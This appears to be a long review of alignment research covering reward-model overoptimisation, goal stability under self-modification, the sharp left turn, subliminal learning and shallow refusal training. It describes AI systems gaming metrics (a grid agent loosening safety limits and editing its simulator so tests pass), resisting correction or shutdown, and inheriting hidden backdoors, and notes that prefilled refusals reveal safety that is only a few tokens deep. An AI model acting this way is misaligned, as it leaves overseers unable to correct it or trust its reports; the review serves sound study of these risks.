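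Now suppose the reward model is exactly right about all answers except one in 10,000, to which it gives an enormous score regardless of quality. The best of 100 answers will nearly always be a good one, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. But 100,000 answers will include about ten of these flukes, and the top scorer will almost certainly be one of them. Its expected quality is only average, so selection gains nothing. A check of the reward model on 1,000 ordinary answers would have had a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. Even 10,000 clean checks would, by the rule of three, be compatible with 30 flukes among the 100,000 answers. An error rate small enough to be reassuring for answers drawn at random therefore gives almost no assurance about the answer a search picks for its high score.

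Whether Goodhart's law is weak or strong depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows this in a simple model where the score is the goal plus an error. The law is weak if the errors follow a bell curve, but strong if they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. In the strong case, a higher score among the top-scoring cases goes with a *worse* result.

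### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together:

- *Regressional.* Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for noise, as in the bell-curve example. This happens with any inexact measure.
- *Extremal.* Selection reaches cases where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low above the speeds it was built for, so its readings stop predicting damage just when the damage is worst.
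- *Causal.* Someone changes the measure without changing the goal. A teacher who raises pupils' grades by altering the records has not taught them anything.
- *Adversarial.* Another party with its own aims exploits the measure. The usual illustration is a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

The length of a chatbot's answers can illustrate more than one of these failures. Longer answers may be better within the range of lengths that human raters saw but worse beyond it, which is an extremal failure. Or informative answers may tend to be both long and good, so padding an answer adds length without adding information, which is a causal failure. An adversarial failure would require a model to work out what the reward model scores highly and deliberately produce it.

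*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online post, objects that this classification's adversarial category is too broad to be useful and that its regressional category does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters for judging companies because a purely regressional error overstates a real improvement, while under the other mechanisms a score can rise as the quality it is meant to measure declines.

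### Measuring the decline

Researchers had often seen this happen in language models, but nobody had measured it carefully, because that would have required an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), all at OpenAI, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold score changed.

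The study used two optimisation methods. In best-of-n selection, the language model generates n answers and the answer with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. The study used the KL divergence to measure how far each method had moved from the original model. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the optimised model is to give an answer than the original was, averaged over the optimised model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n selection, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms.

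With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the original model's average score set to zero, the gold score R followed two simple curves:

- for best-of-n selection, R = d(a − b·d);
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b·log d).

Here a reflects how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and b how quickly the proxy's errors take the improvement away. Both depend on the method and on the proxy. Suppose, for illustration, that a = 1 and b = 0.25 in the best-of-n formula:

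| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The true score peaks with about 150 answers to choose from, and with 24 million, the selected answers are no better than the original model's average. The proxy score generally kept rising in the experiments, so a company that watched only the proxy would see steady progress even after the true score began to fall.

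The curve is more reliable for some rows than for others. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The last row is far beyond the range they tested.

The averages in the experiment hide variation between individual answers. In one example, the model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, the top-scoring answer was a muddled one about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score than the sponge and a much lower gold score. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. The gold model makes mistakes too, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up doesn't capture the gap between its labels and what people want.

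Gao and colleagues attribute the coefficient a mainly to regressional error and the coefficient b mainly to extremal error. Normally distributed regressional error could not have made the gold score fall, so either the errors were not normally distributed or another mechanism was involved. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so their scores were harder to exploit. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so no adversarial failures occurred. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

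### What later work confirmed and corrected

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods have the same problem, even though they have no separate proxy score to exploit. With GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true answer quality, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, an obvious possible cause, did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

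Gao and colleagues could not determine exactly how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a rule in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true score achievable with a proxy grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the idealised version of this rule, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, yields only about 40% more improvement.

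The fit was very close when the labels were exact and slightly looser when they were noisy. For the smallest proxy, though, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as its square root, so the exact form is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns to data. Aouad and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model, that no method of using the comparisons can gain more than this. They have not yet tested the rule with human judges, or by training a model instead of choosing among its answers.

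### From a falling curve to robust alignment

Robust alignment is alignment that would still hold if someone optimised the system much harder, or if it modified itself or built its successors. Critics often cite Goodhart's law as the reason to doubt that present techniques provide it. Their argument has five premises:

1. Developers optimise a model for a measure that only approximates what they want.
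2. The measure has errors that ordinary testing does not find.
3. More capable systems will optimise hard enough to reach those errors.
4. What they reach will be harmful, not merely disappointing.
5. Nobody will stop the optimisation or correct the measure in time.

Together, these would mean that a model which behaves well today will have dangerous successors. A critic of a company's publicity need only show that the measure may have errors outside the range anyone checked to establish that good test results are not evidence of robust alignment.

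Developers who use RLHF are plainly optimising an approximate measure. This is less true when they train a model to imitate what people do, because imitation rewards the model's actions themselves and not their outcomes. Ordinary testing misses errors because rare failures are unlikely to appear in a limited number of tests.

The evidence that more capable models optimise more strongly is mixed. Gao and colleagues expected a larger language model to exploit a proxy sooner. But when they compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This counts against the idea that a more capable model automatically exploits its reward model more. However, it is only one comparison between two sizes of an old model, neither of which could plan how to exploit the proxy.

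The step from disappointing to harmful is the hardest to establish. In the worked curve, 24 million samples bring the answers back to where they started, which wastes effort but is not a disaster. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), reserve "catastrophic" for something worse. They compare the value of the world if nobody deploys an AI agent with the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The second value is usually far lower, because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves. An agent is catastrophic if it undoes the benefits of that work.

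Competition for resources is one reason to expect such an outcome. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) summarises a formal result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that omitting some of what we care about from an AI system's goal can be catastrophic once the system uses resources optimally. Such a system treats anything the goal omits as a resource for achieving what the goal includes.

In an earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to prove that catastrophe is the normal result when an agent that knows its environment maximises a fixed objective defined over outcomes. They argue that the danger comes from competence, because a superintelligent robot pursuing a random objective will rearrange the world towards an arbitrary end, whereas a robot controlled by a random neural network will just fall over. Their practical example is a coding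 agent that runs the software of an electricity grid and scores well if there are few outages and the code passes its simulated tests. Since most outages are protective shutdowns, the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. This improves its score but increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

Marklund and colleagues' main theorem shows that a safe objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about the designer's wishes. Here p is the largest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any single outcome, and D depends on the gap between the safety threshold and the value of pursuing an unrelated objective. If the threshold is 0.5 and the value of an unrelated objective (with an allowance for its spread) is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer then needs at least 2.3 million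 yes-or-no judgements, which a rich company could perhaps collect. If p is one in a trillion, the designer needs at least 2.3 trillion, which nobody could collect. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is prohibitive, but they base this on informal estimates of the quantities, not measurements.

The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but machine learning depends on similar cases having similar values. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a value, and argue that the minimum stays huge if the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. That condition seems doubtful for a broad group such as "the grid keeps running safely", which an agent could reach by many other routes if one were blocked. The paper makes the worry precise and shows what would have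 to be true for it to come about, but does not show that real training meets those conditions.

### Limiting the errors

Defenders of present techniques can reply that Goodhart's law is dangerous when errors are large, and that developers can keep errors small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when this works for RLHF with its usual penalty for drifting from the original model, measured by KL divergence. If the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, the penalty may not help. Suppose one in a million of the original model's answers is worthless but gets a score of a million from the reward model. Training could make the model give such answers one time in 1,000 and behave normally otherwise. Its average score would rise by about 1,000 at a KL divergence of only about 0.006, but its answers would be no better.

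If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, true quality can rise without limit as the penalty is relaxed. Capping the reward also rules out the catastrophic case. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Even a deliberate search for text strings with extreme scores found only modest ones.

This does support the defenders, but independence is a demanding condition and, as Kwa and colleagues say, it doesn't seem to hold in practice. If a reward model overrates long answers, its errors depend on length, which is also related to quality. Future rewards may also come from sources with heavier tails than a small reward model. And a ceiling on the score doesn't ensure that the answers that reach it are good.

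A related remedy is to train several reward models and trust a score only to the extent that they agree. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such ensembles, and other deliberately pessimistic scoring methods, reduced the harm from overoptimisation. But reward models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the score is right.

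### Stopping in time

Developers can also stop optimising before the true score falls. In the worked example, they would pick the best of 150 answers rather than the best of 24 million. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early in their experiments. It made the gold score level off sooner but did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance from the original model, although they suspected that other training settings might give a different result.

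Marklund and colleagues prove, in what they call Goldilocks' Law, that with even a little information about the designer's wishes, optimisation can beat doing nothing, given a suitable objective and the right limit on optimisation. The rule from Aouad and colleagues gives a rough idea of that limit, since the permissible KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Researchers can use the gold model in an experiment to find the point where further optimisation makes answers worse, but a developer has no gold model and must rely on people to notice the decline, which they may miss when they can't judge the work. Stopping early also means giving up whatever a stronger system could have achieved. A model that behaves well because its developers stopped in time is evidence of their restraint at that level of optimisation, but it doesn't show that optimising the same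 measure harder would be safe.

### Refreshing the measure

Instead of stopping, developers can collect new human judgements on the optimised model's answers and use them to train a new reward model. This checks the measure on the kinds of answers the model now gives, so what was strong optimisation becomes mild again. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual learning of human preferences as a possible remedy, and their theorem applies only to fixed objectives.

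Gao and colleagues estimated that dividing reinforcement learning into k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model in each, raises the final gold score by b·d·log k. With a = 1 and b = 0.25 again, and d = 20, a single round gives a score of about 5.0, two rounds give 8.5, four give 12.0 and eight give 15.4. Every doubling adds the same amount, so each further round adds less than the one before. The calculation assumes that a and b stay constant across rounds, and it must fail at some point, because otherwise the score could be raised without limit by adding rounds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining slows overoptimisation but with diminishing gains.

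Refreshing is probably the best of these remedies for chatbots, because people can usually see and correct their mistakes before the next round. It offers less protection when the judges are fooled, since their new labels would repeat the old error. It also comes too late for irreversible mistakes made between rounds, as when a grid operator learns only from a blackout that the safety limits were too loose.

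### Learning the goal itself

Some people reject the idea that a trained model pursues a high score. Training uses the reward to shape the model, but the finished model may have learned what the developers meant, and so need not exploit the reward model's mistakes even if it could find them. Similarly, a child whose parents reward honesty with sweets may grow up to value honesty itself. Kwa and colleagues argue that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does with imperfect rewards, so something else must be helping. Models may be learning the intended goal, or the errors of today's reward models may just have been mild.

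If the objection is right, the argument from Goodhart's law is much weaker, because the model would be pursuing the goal and not the measure. But tests made up of familiar situations can't confirm this, because a model would also pass them if it had learned something that only matches the goal in those situations. To tell the difference, researchers have to create cases where the measure rewards something the developers would not want, such as editing a failing test instead of fixing the code, and see what the model does.

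## Alignment that would survive self-modification

A model that passes such a test because it has learned the goal its developers intended could still lose that goal if it is later changed. A reflectively stable agent would choose to keep its goals and safeguards if it could rewrite itself. Robust alignment requires this property or a substitute, because a safeguard that a system would remove at the first opportunity protects people only until then.

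People use "self-modification" for situations that differ in who decides what changes. An agent may rewrite itself, for instance by editing its source code. It may build a successor, a separate and probably more capable system whose decisions it can't work out in advance. Or a company may use its current model to help train the next one, by writing code, producing training data and grading answers, as AI companies already do. In this last case, staff still choose what to train and can discard the result, so the most important factor is what the old model passes on, intentionally or not. A theorem about agents that rewrite themselves is therefore weak evidence about a company's next chatbot, and success in retraining chatbots is weak evidence about such agents.

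### Why an agent would keep its goals

The classic argument for goal stability is in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008). An agent will usually achieve more of its goal if its future self has the same goal, so it has a reason to refuse any change to its goals. Omohundro calls this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless someone counteracts it. He also expects self-improving systems to make their goals more exact. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagines a chess program that must also play checkers and so has to weigh one game against the other, which it can do with a utility function that gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is.

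Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized the argument and found that it depends on how the agent calculates value. In their model, the agent chooses at each step both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

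As a made-up example, suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step if it keeps playing, but would play carelessly after the change and earn only 0.1. Suppose also that it discounts reward by a factor of 0.9 per step, so that a steady reward of r is worth r / (1 − 0.9) = 10r in total.

| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Whose future moves it predicts | Value of playing on | Value of the change |
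|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either version's | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present self's | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present one | Its changed self's | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because its future self will consider everything perfect. The ignorant agent doesn't realise the change would affect its play, so it has no preference and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses because, by its present standards, its future self would play worse chess.

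Everitt and colleagues prove the general version. If a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its utility function, every policy it later switches to will also be optimal by that original function. It can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Hibbard's earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that the agent changes itself only when the change is strictly better. Everitt and colleagues dropped that assumption, so their result also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

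This result is less reassuring than it sounds. Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", because these agents are defined as judging everything by their original utility function. They also assume that the agent knows what each modification would do, and their theorem covers only changes to the utility function. The chess agent might still hack the program that runs the board and make it report false wins, which is closer to how a model exploits errors in its reward.

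The theorem applies to a real system only if that system judges its plans as a realistic agent does, which is an empirical question. Everitt and colleagues warn that agents built to maximise reward at each moment have an incentive to modify themselves. But training a language model with rewards doesn't settle whether it calculates value in any of the three ways, and if so, which.

### A stable goal can be the wrong one

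The theorem applies equally to bad goals and good ones. Suppose the company wanted the chess agent to teach beginners but rewarded it for winning. When an engineer tries to change the reward, a realistic agent uses its present utility function to compare the futures with and without the change. It would win fewer games if it taught, so it treats the correction as a change to avoid, much as it treated the bug.

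Everitt and colleagues point out a similar problem with agents that are supposed to learn people's values. If learning changes the agent's utility function, the agent will have an incentive to stop learning, because it would later pursue things its present function does not favour. A designer can try to avoid this by giving the agent a fixed goal, such as doing what people want, and treating everything it learns as evidence about what that is. The agent would then protect any error in the fixed goal. Realistic agents may also switch off any exploration their designers built in, since trying unpromising actions lowers expected utility in the short run, even though it may be the only way to discover that a belief is wrong.

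Designers want an agent that keeps good goals but also accepts correction. Alignment researchers call the second property corrigibility. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes it as having no desire to interfere when someone comes to modify the system, either by preventing the change or by manipulating that person into making it.

If a model resists attempts to train away its values, a company could misuse that evidence by announcing that the model's good values are deeply ingrained. The same resistance would make it harder for the company to correct the values if they turned out to be slightly wrong. Whether resistance is good news depends on how good the values are, which resistance alone can't show.

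### The Löbian obstacle

The agents in the chess example can predict how a changed version of themselves would behave. An agent can't do this with a more capable successor, since an agent that could predict all its successor's chess moves could play them itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle. An agent has to base its trust in a successor on the successor's general properties, without knowing what it will do.

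Mathematical proof seems an attractive basis for trusting an agent to modify itself, because small risks add up. An agent with a 1-in-1,000 chance of spoiling its goals at each modification has only a 37% chance of keeping them through 1,000 modifications. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore studied agents that approve a successor only if they can prove it safe. Yudkowsky announced the results in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. The agents are called "tiling" because each one approves a similar successor, like identical tiles repeating across a floor. The most straightforward way to build such agents did not work.

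To see why, imagine an agent that controls a steam boiler. It uses a valve setting only after proving that the setting is safe in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. It wants to hand the boiler over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. The agent might reason as follows:

1. Suppose the successor chooses setting 7.
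2. Then the successor has proved in T that setting 7 is safe.
3. Therefore setting 7 is safe.

The successor's design guarantees the move from 1 to 2. The move from 2 to 3 needs a further claim, that *if T proves setting 7 safe, then setting 7 is safe*. Anyone who trusts T will accept this claim, but the agent has to prove it inside T. By Löb's theorem, T can prove it only if T can also prove outright that setting 7 is safe. The agent could therefore approve the successor's choices only where it could have found a proof itself, which defeats much of the purpose of building a better successor.

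The reason is that arithmetic can express this self-referential sentence, L: "If T proves L, then setting 7 is safe." Suppose T contains the trusting claim about setting 7, and suppose T proves L. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves L. Together with L, this gives a proof in T that setting 7 is safe, so by the trusting claim, setting 7 is safe. Therefore, if T proves L, setting 7 is safe. This is L, so T has now proved L, and it follows that setting 7 is safe.

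A system that trusted all its own proofs could approve a boiler setting without anyone having looked at the boiler. The same reasoning would approve a setting that bursts the boiler, so the system could prove anything. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls a system's inability to trust its proofs in this way the Löbian obstacle.

The agent can avoid the obstacle by building a successor that reasons in a weaker system. If it adds to T the assumption that T's proofs are reliable, it can approve a successor that uses plain T. That successor can't approve another that uses plain T, so it has to choose something weaker still. An agent that starts with five such assumptions stacked on top of one another can have five generations of successors before the assumptions run out. Each generation has weaker grounds for trust than the last, even though the purpose was to build better agents.

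### Trust without proof

People trust colleagues and their own future selves without proving anything about them. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, which suggests that agents could also trust without proof. They say a property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it, and they sketch some results for agents that maximise expected utility.

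They study agents that use updateless decision theory, which means choosing the action one would have wanted to commit to before knowing which situation would arise. One version chooses a policy in advance, with a response for every possible situation. As long as rewards depend only on outward behaviour, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because some policy without self-modification produces the same outward behaviour and earns the same reward.

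Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation has already decided everything, leaving no later self to trust, and because nobody could build a powerful agent that way. They also consider a version that chooses each response when the situation arises, but it can fall into traps. For example, someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time and asks again. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. An agent that is more than two-thirds sure that its other choice is red does better with red, although it would earn more by always pressing green. It might therefore want to rewrite itself to guarantee that its later choice is green.

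If we assume that no such traps exist, the agent has no reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues call it a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They then consider narrower assumptions. One requires, roughly, that the agent expect its later choice to turn out at least as well as any choice it could commit to now. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of unrefereed notes, relaxes this for agents that predict their own future choices imperfectly. Any prediction error carries into the final result without growing, but it has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, and the notes do not prove that it will.

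No company trains models to act only on proofs, so the Löbian obstacle is not an objection to present techniques. A commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement granted that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that the work would help anyone build a safe AI, and that people who build AI might solve the problem along the way. The commenter defended the work on the grounds that the problem is clear enough that you can find out whether your answer is right, which seems fair. Demski and colleagues also write that such theorems have a long way to go before they lead to practical advice. If a company claimed that its models' alignment would carry over to the systems those models build, it could not support the claim with existing theory, even for an agent whose goals it had specified perfectly.

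### The sharp left turn

The arguments so far concern agents that already have definite goals. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares makes a broader prediction about trained systems. He expects that some system will eventually become able to master fields far beyond its training, such as physics and bioengineering. He calls this a "sharp left turn" and thinks the system's good behaviour will not extend to the new fields along with its abilities.

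Soares's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors whose hunger and sexual desire led them to leave more descendants. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they did not make it their aim. They invented contraception and went on enjoying food. Soares also imagines a company called OpenMind that trains systems to follow instructions in video games, to let certain characters switch them off, and to answer moral questions correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. Then a system suddenly becomes much more capable and is no longer willing to be switched off, because staying on is useful for almost any goal.

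Soares explains the difference by arguing that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, just as different ways of counting apples lead to the same arithmetic. In his view, nothing comparable draws a system's goals towards those of its developers. He adds that he does not mean self-improvement in particular, since humans surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

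The prediction fits Omohundro's argument better than one might expect. People who understand evolution don't want to rewire themselves to eat only in order to reproduce. They are fairly stable, but they preserve the desires they have rather than the result that selection favoured. If training gives a system only a rough substitute for the intended goal, a drive to preserve its goals will lead it to preserve the substitute.

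The analogy is weaker as a forecast about AI. Developers can look for a problem and change the training, whereas natural selection had no foresight. Soares agrees that this gives developers a better chance, but doesn't think it is enough. His conclusion depends on the empirical premises that capabilities will jump abruptly into new areas and that the good behaviour produced by training is shallow. Evolution is one example of each, but it is very different from training a language model.

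Soares also predicted that systems would improve on "various 'alignment' metrics" before the turn and that this would create a false sense of security. Rising scores do little to decide between his view and the view that a company's techniques work, because they would be expected under both. A company that offers them as an answer to Soares has not understood his argument, but critics can't count them in his favour either.

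Soares concedes that, if he is right, sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could systems that pass some threshold of ability without a turn. He can't specify the threshold but hopes to recognise it when he sees it. Capability has grown quickly since then, though so far without an obvious jump, which is some evidence against the abruptness premise. The evidence would be stronger if he had named a threshold that models have since passed. In a follow-up post, he reviewed research proposals of the time and concluded that most neglected the problem.

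### Correcting one generation with the help of the last

Paul Christiano defended a more hopeful view in essays published before Soares's post. He argued that a system does not need perfect values to be safe, as long as it is roughly corrigible. Such a system would help people notice its flaws and would prefer successors that also accept correction, so small errors would shrink from one generation to the next.

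Whether this works depends on how much of its error rate each model passes on to the next. Suppose a model goes against its developers' intentions in 1% of some set of situations, and each new model inherits a fraction r of the previous model's error rate and adds one percentage point of its own. If r is 0.5, the error rate rises toward 2% but never exceeds it. If r is 1.1, because flawed models correct their successors badly, the error rate reaches about 19% after ten generations and keeps growing. Christiano's argument holds only if r is below 1. A corrigible system may well keep it there, but we can't know without measuring r, and r could change once people no longer understand the corrections.

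Defenders of iteration point out that developers can realign each generation of models without the old model's cooperation, by testing the new one, finding what is wrong and training again. This is a reasonable description of what companies do now. But realignment, like refreshing a reward model, comes too late to prevent irreversible mistakes. It also assumes that retraining removes the flaw itself and not just its symptoms in the test. By Goodhart's law, removing the flaw gets harder the more developers train against the same test.

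*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the dispute, compares Soares's claim with the opposite one, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. If people keep watching a system and giving it feedback as it enters new fields, its good behaviour may extend to them, but a system that works and learns alone gets no such feedback. The reviewer is mostly pessimistic but suggests some approaches that might work.

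This seems the most useful way to state the dispute, because we can observe how closely people supervise AI development. It also shows why past success with iteration is limited evidence. People checked every successful generation so far, so we can't infer from the record how the process would go without them.

### What a model can pass on unnoticed

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, an effect that bears on what r might be. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats.

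Cloud and colleagues attribute this effect to the teacher and student starting from the same model. The teacher's preference for cats slightly alters all its outputs, including numbers. Because the student has the same starting point, training it to imitate those outputs shifts its internal weights in a similar direction, and it acquires the preference too. Companies commonly train models on text that other models wrote, after filtering out unwanted content, but no ordinary filter would remove these numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), later researchers found that some capabilities pass to students in the same way, as do backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger.

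Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which saves compute by leaving a model's weights alone and training a small addition to them. A higher rank makes the addition larger. Before training, a Qwen model named wolves 9% of the time. After they trained it on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it named them 1% of the time at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. When they removed the prompt used in training, the rank-32 model named wolves in only 13% of answers.

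In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that subliminal learning is not only a LoRA artefact, since it also occurred when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small model. They also found it, though much more weakly, between models with different starting points, training data, sizes and designs. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the animal than any student in the comparison group, and these students typically gave the animal a probability 35 percentage points higher than a matched control did. Between the Pythia and OLMo families, only 14% of students exceeded the whole comparison group, typically by 2.5 points.

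By contrast, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction, in tests with cats, dogs and tigers. The two results are compatible if transfer between families is real but usually too small to detect in a handful of runs. Tang and colleagues did thousands of runs, on much smaller models.

Some of the hidden signal is simply how often the teacher uses each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, Pythia models kept between 40% and 92% of the transferred preference, but OLMo models kept only 5% to 36%. A company could look for unusual frequencies, but the OLMo result suggests that it would miss much of the signal in some models. It would also have to know which traits to test for afterwards. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*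 (2026), a student sometimes took on a related trait, such as a preference for a different colour, more strongly than it took on the teacher's own trait.

These experiments fall well short of showing that one commercial model has corrupted the next. The traits are mostly trivial preferences that researchers planted, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* notes that such experiments can't tell whether a student model has learned to love owls or merely to think of them more often. Good traits could also pass on in the same way as bad ones. But the experiments do undermine the assurance that a new model can't have inherited a flaw if its developers removed every visible trace of that flaw from its training data. This assurance is weakest when a company trains a model on the outputs of a closely related one, because transfer is then strongest.

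### How much of the work AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives figures for how far the company's models have taken over the development of their successors. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with AI as they would have without it, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

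Anthropic distinguishes between carrying out research and deciding what to research. It tests each new Claude model by having it rewrite the code that trains a small AI model so that the code runs faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. But people set the goal and the correctness checks in advance, and Anthropic acknowledges that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals. Claude agents have also carried out an alignment research project for Anthropic, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

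To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude what it would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Anthropic cautions that it deliberately selected moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the comparison isn't a fair contest between people and models. The judge was also another Claude. The 64% is more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether a model could direct research.

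These figures don't measure alignment, and a company could report all of them accurately whether r was above or below 1. They do bear on how long the argument from iteration will describe what companies do. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and an automated Claude reviewer already examines each proposed change before it is merged. Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website. Most of those bugs were mistakes by human engineers. Code that Claude wrote is a harder test, because the author and the reviewer may have the same blind spots, and a flaw that both share is the kind that would survive into the next model. Researchers could test for this by planting a known flaw in a model, letting the model help build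 and check its successor, and measuring how much of the flaw remains in the successor.

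## What experiments show about how far present techniques reach

Nobody can yet test directly whether a model's good behaviour would survive self-modification. Researchers instead test whether it survives milder changes, such as supplying the first words of the model's answer, training it a little further or giving it a different kind of task. A technique that fails one of these tests can hardly support a claim of robust alignment. Passing a test is stronger evidence the more the test differs from the training.

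### Refusals a few words deep

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied where in an answer safety training has its effect. They compared two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, before and after safety training. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

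Without safety training, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test instructions. Forcing its answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate to 2.1%, because text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. The safety-trained version differed mainly in the first few tokens of its answers, so safety training seems to have changed little more than how the answers begin.

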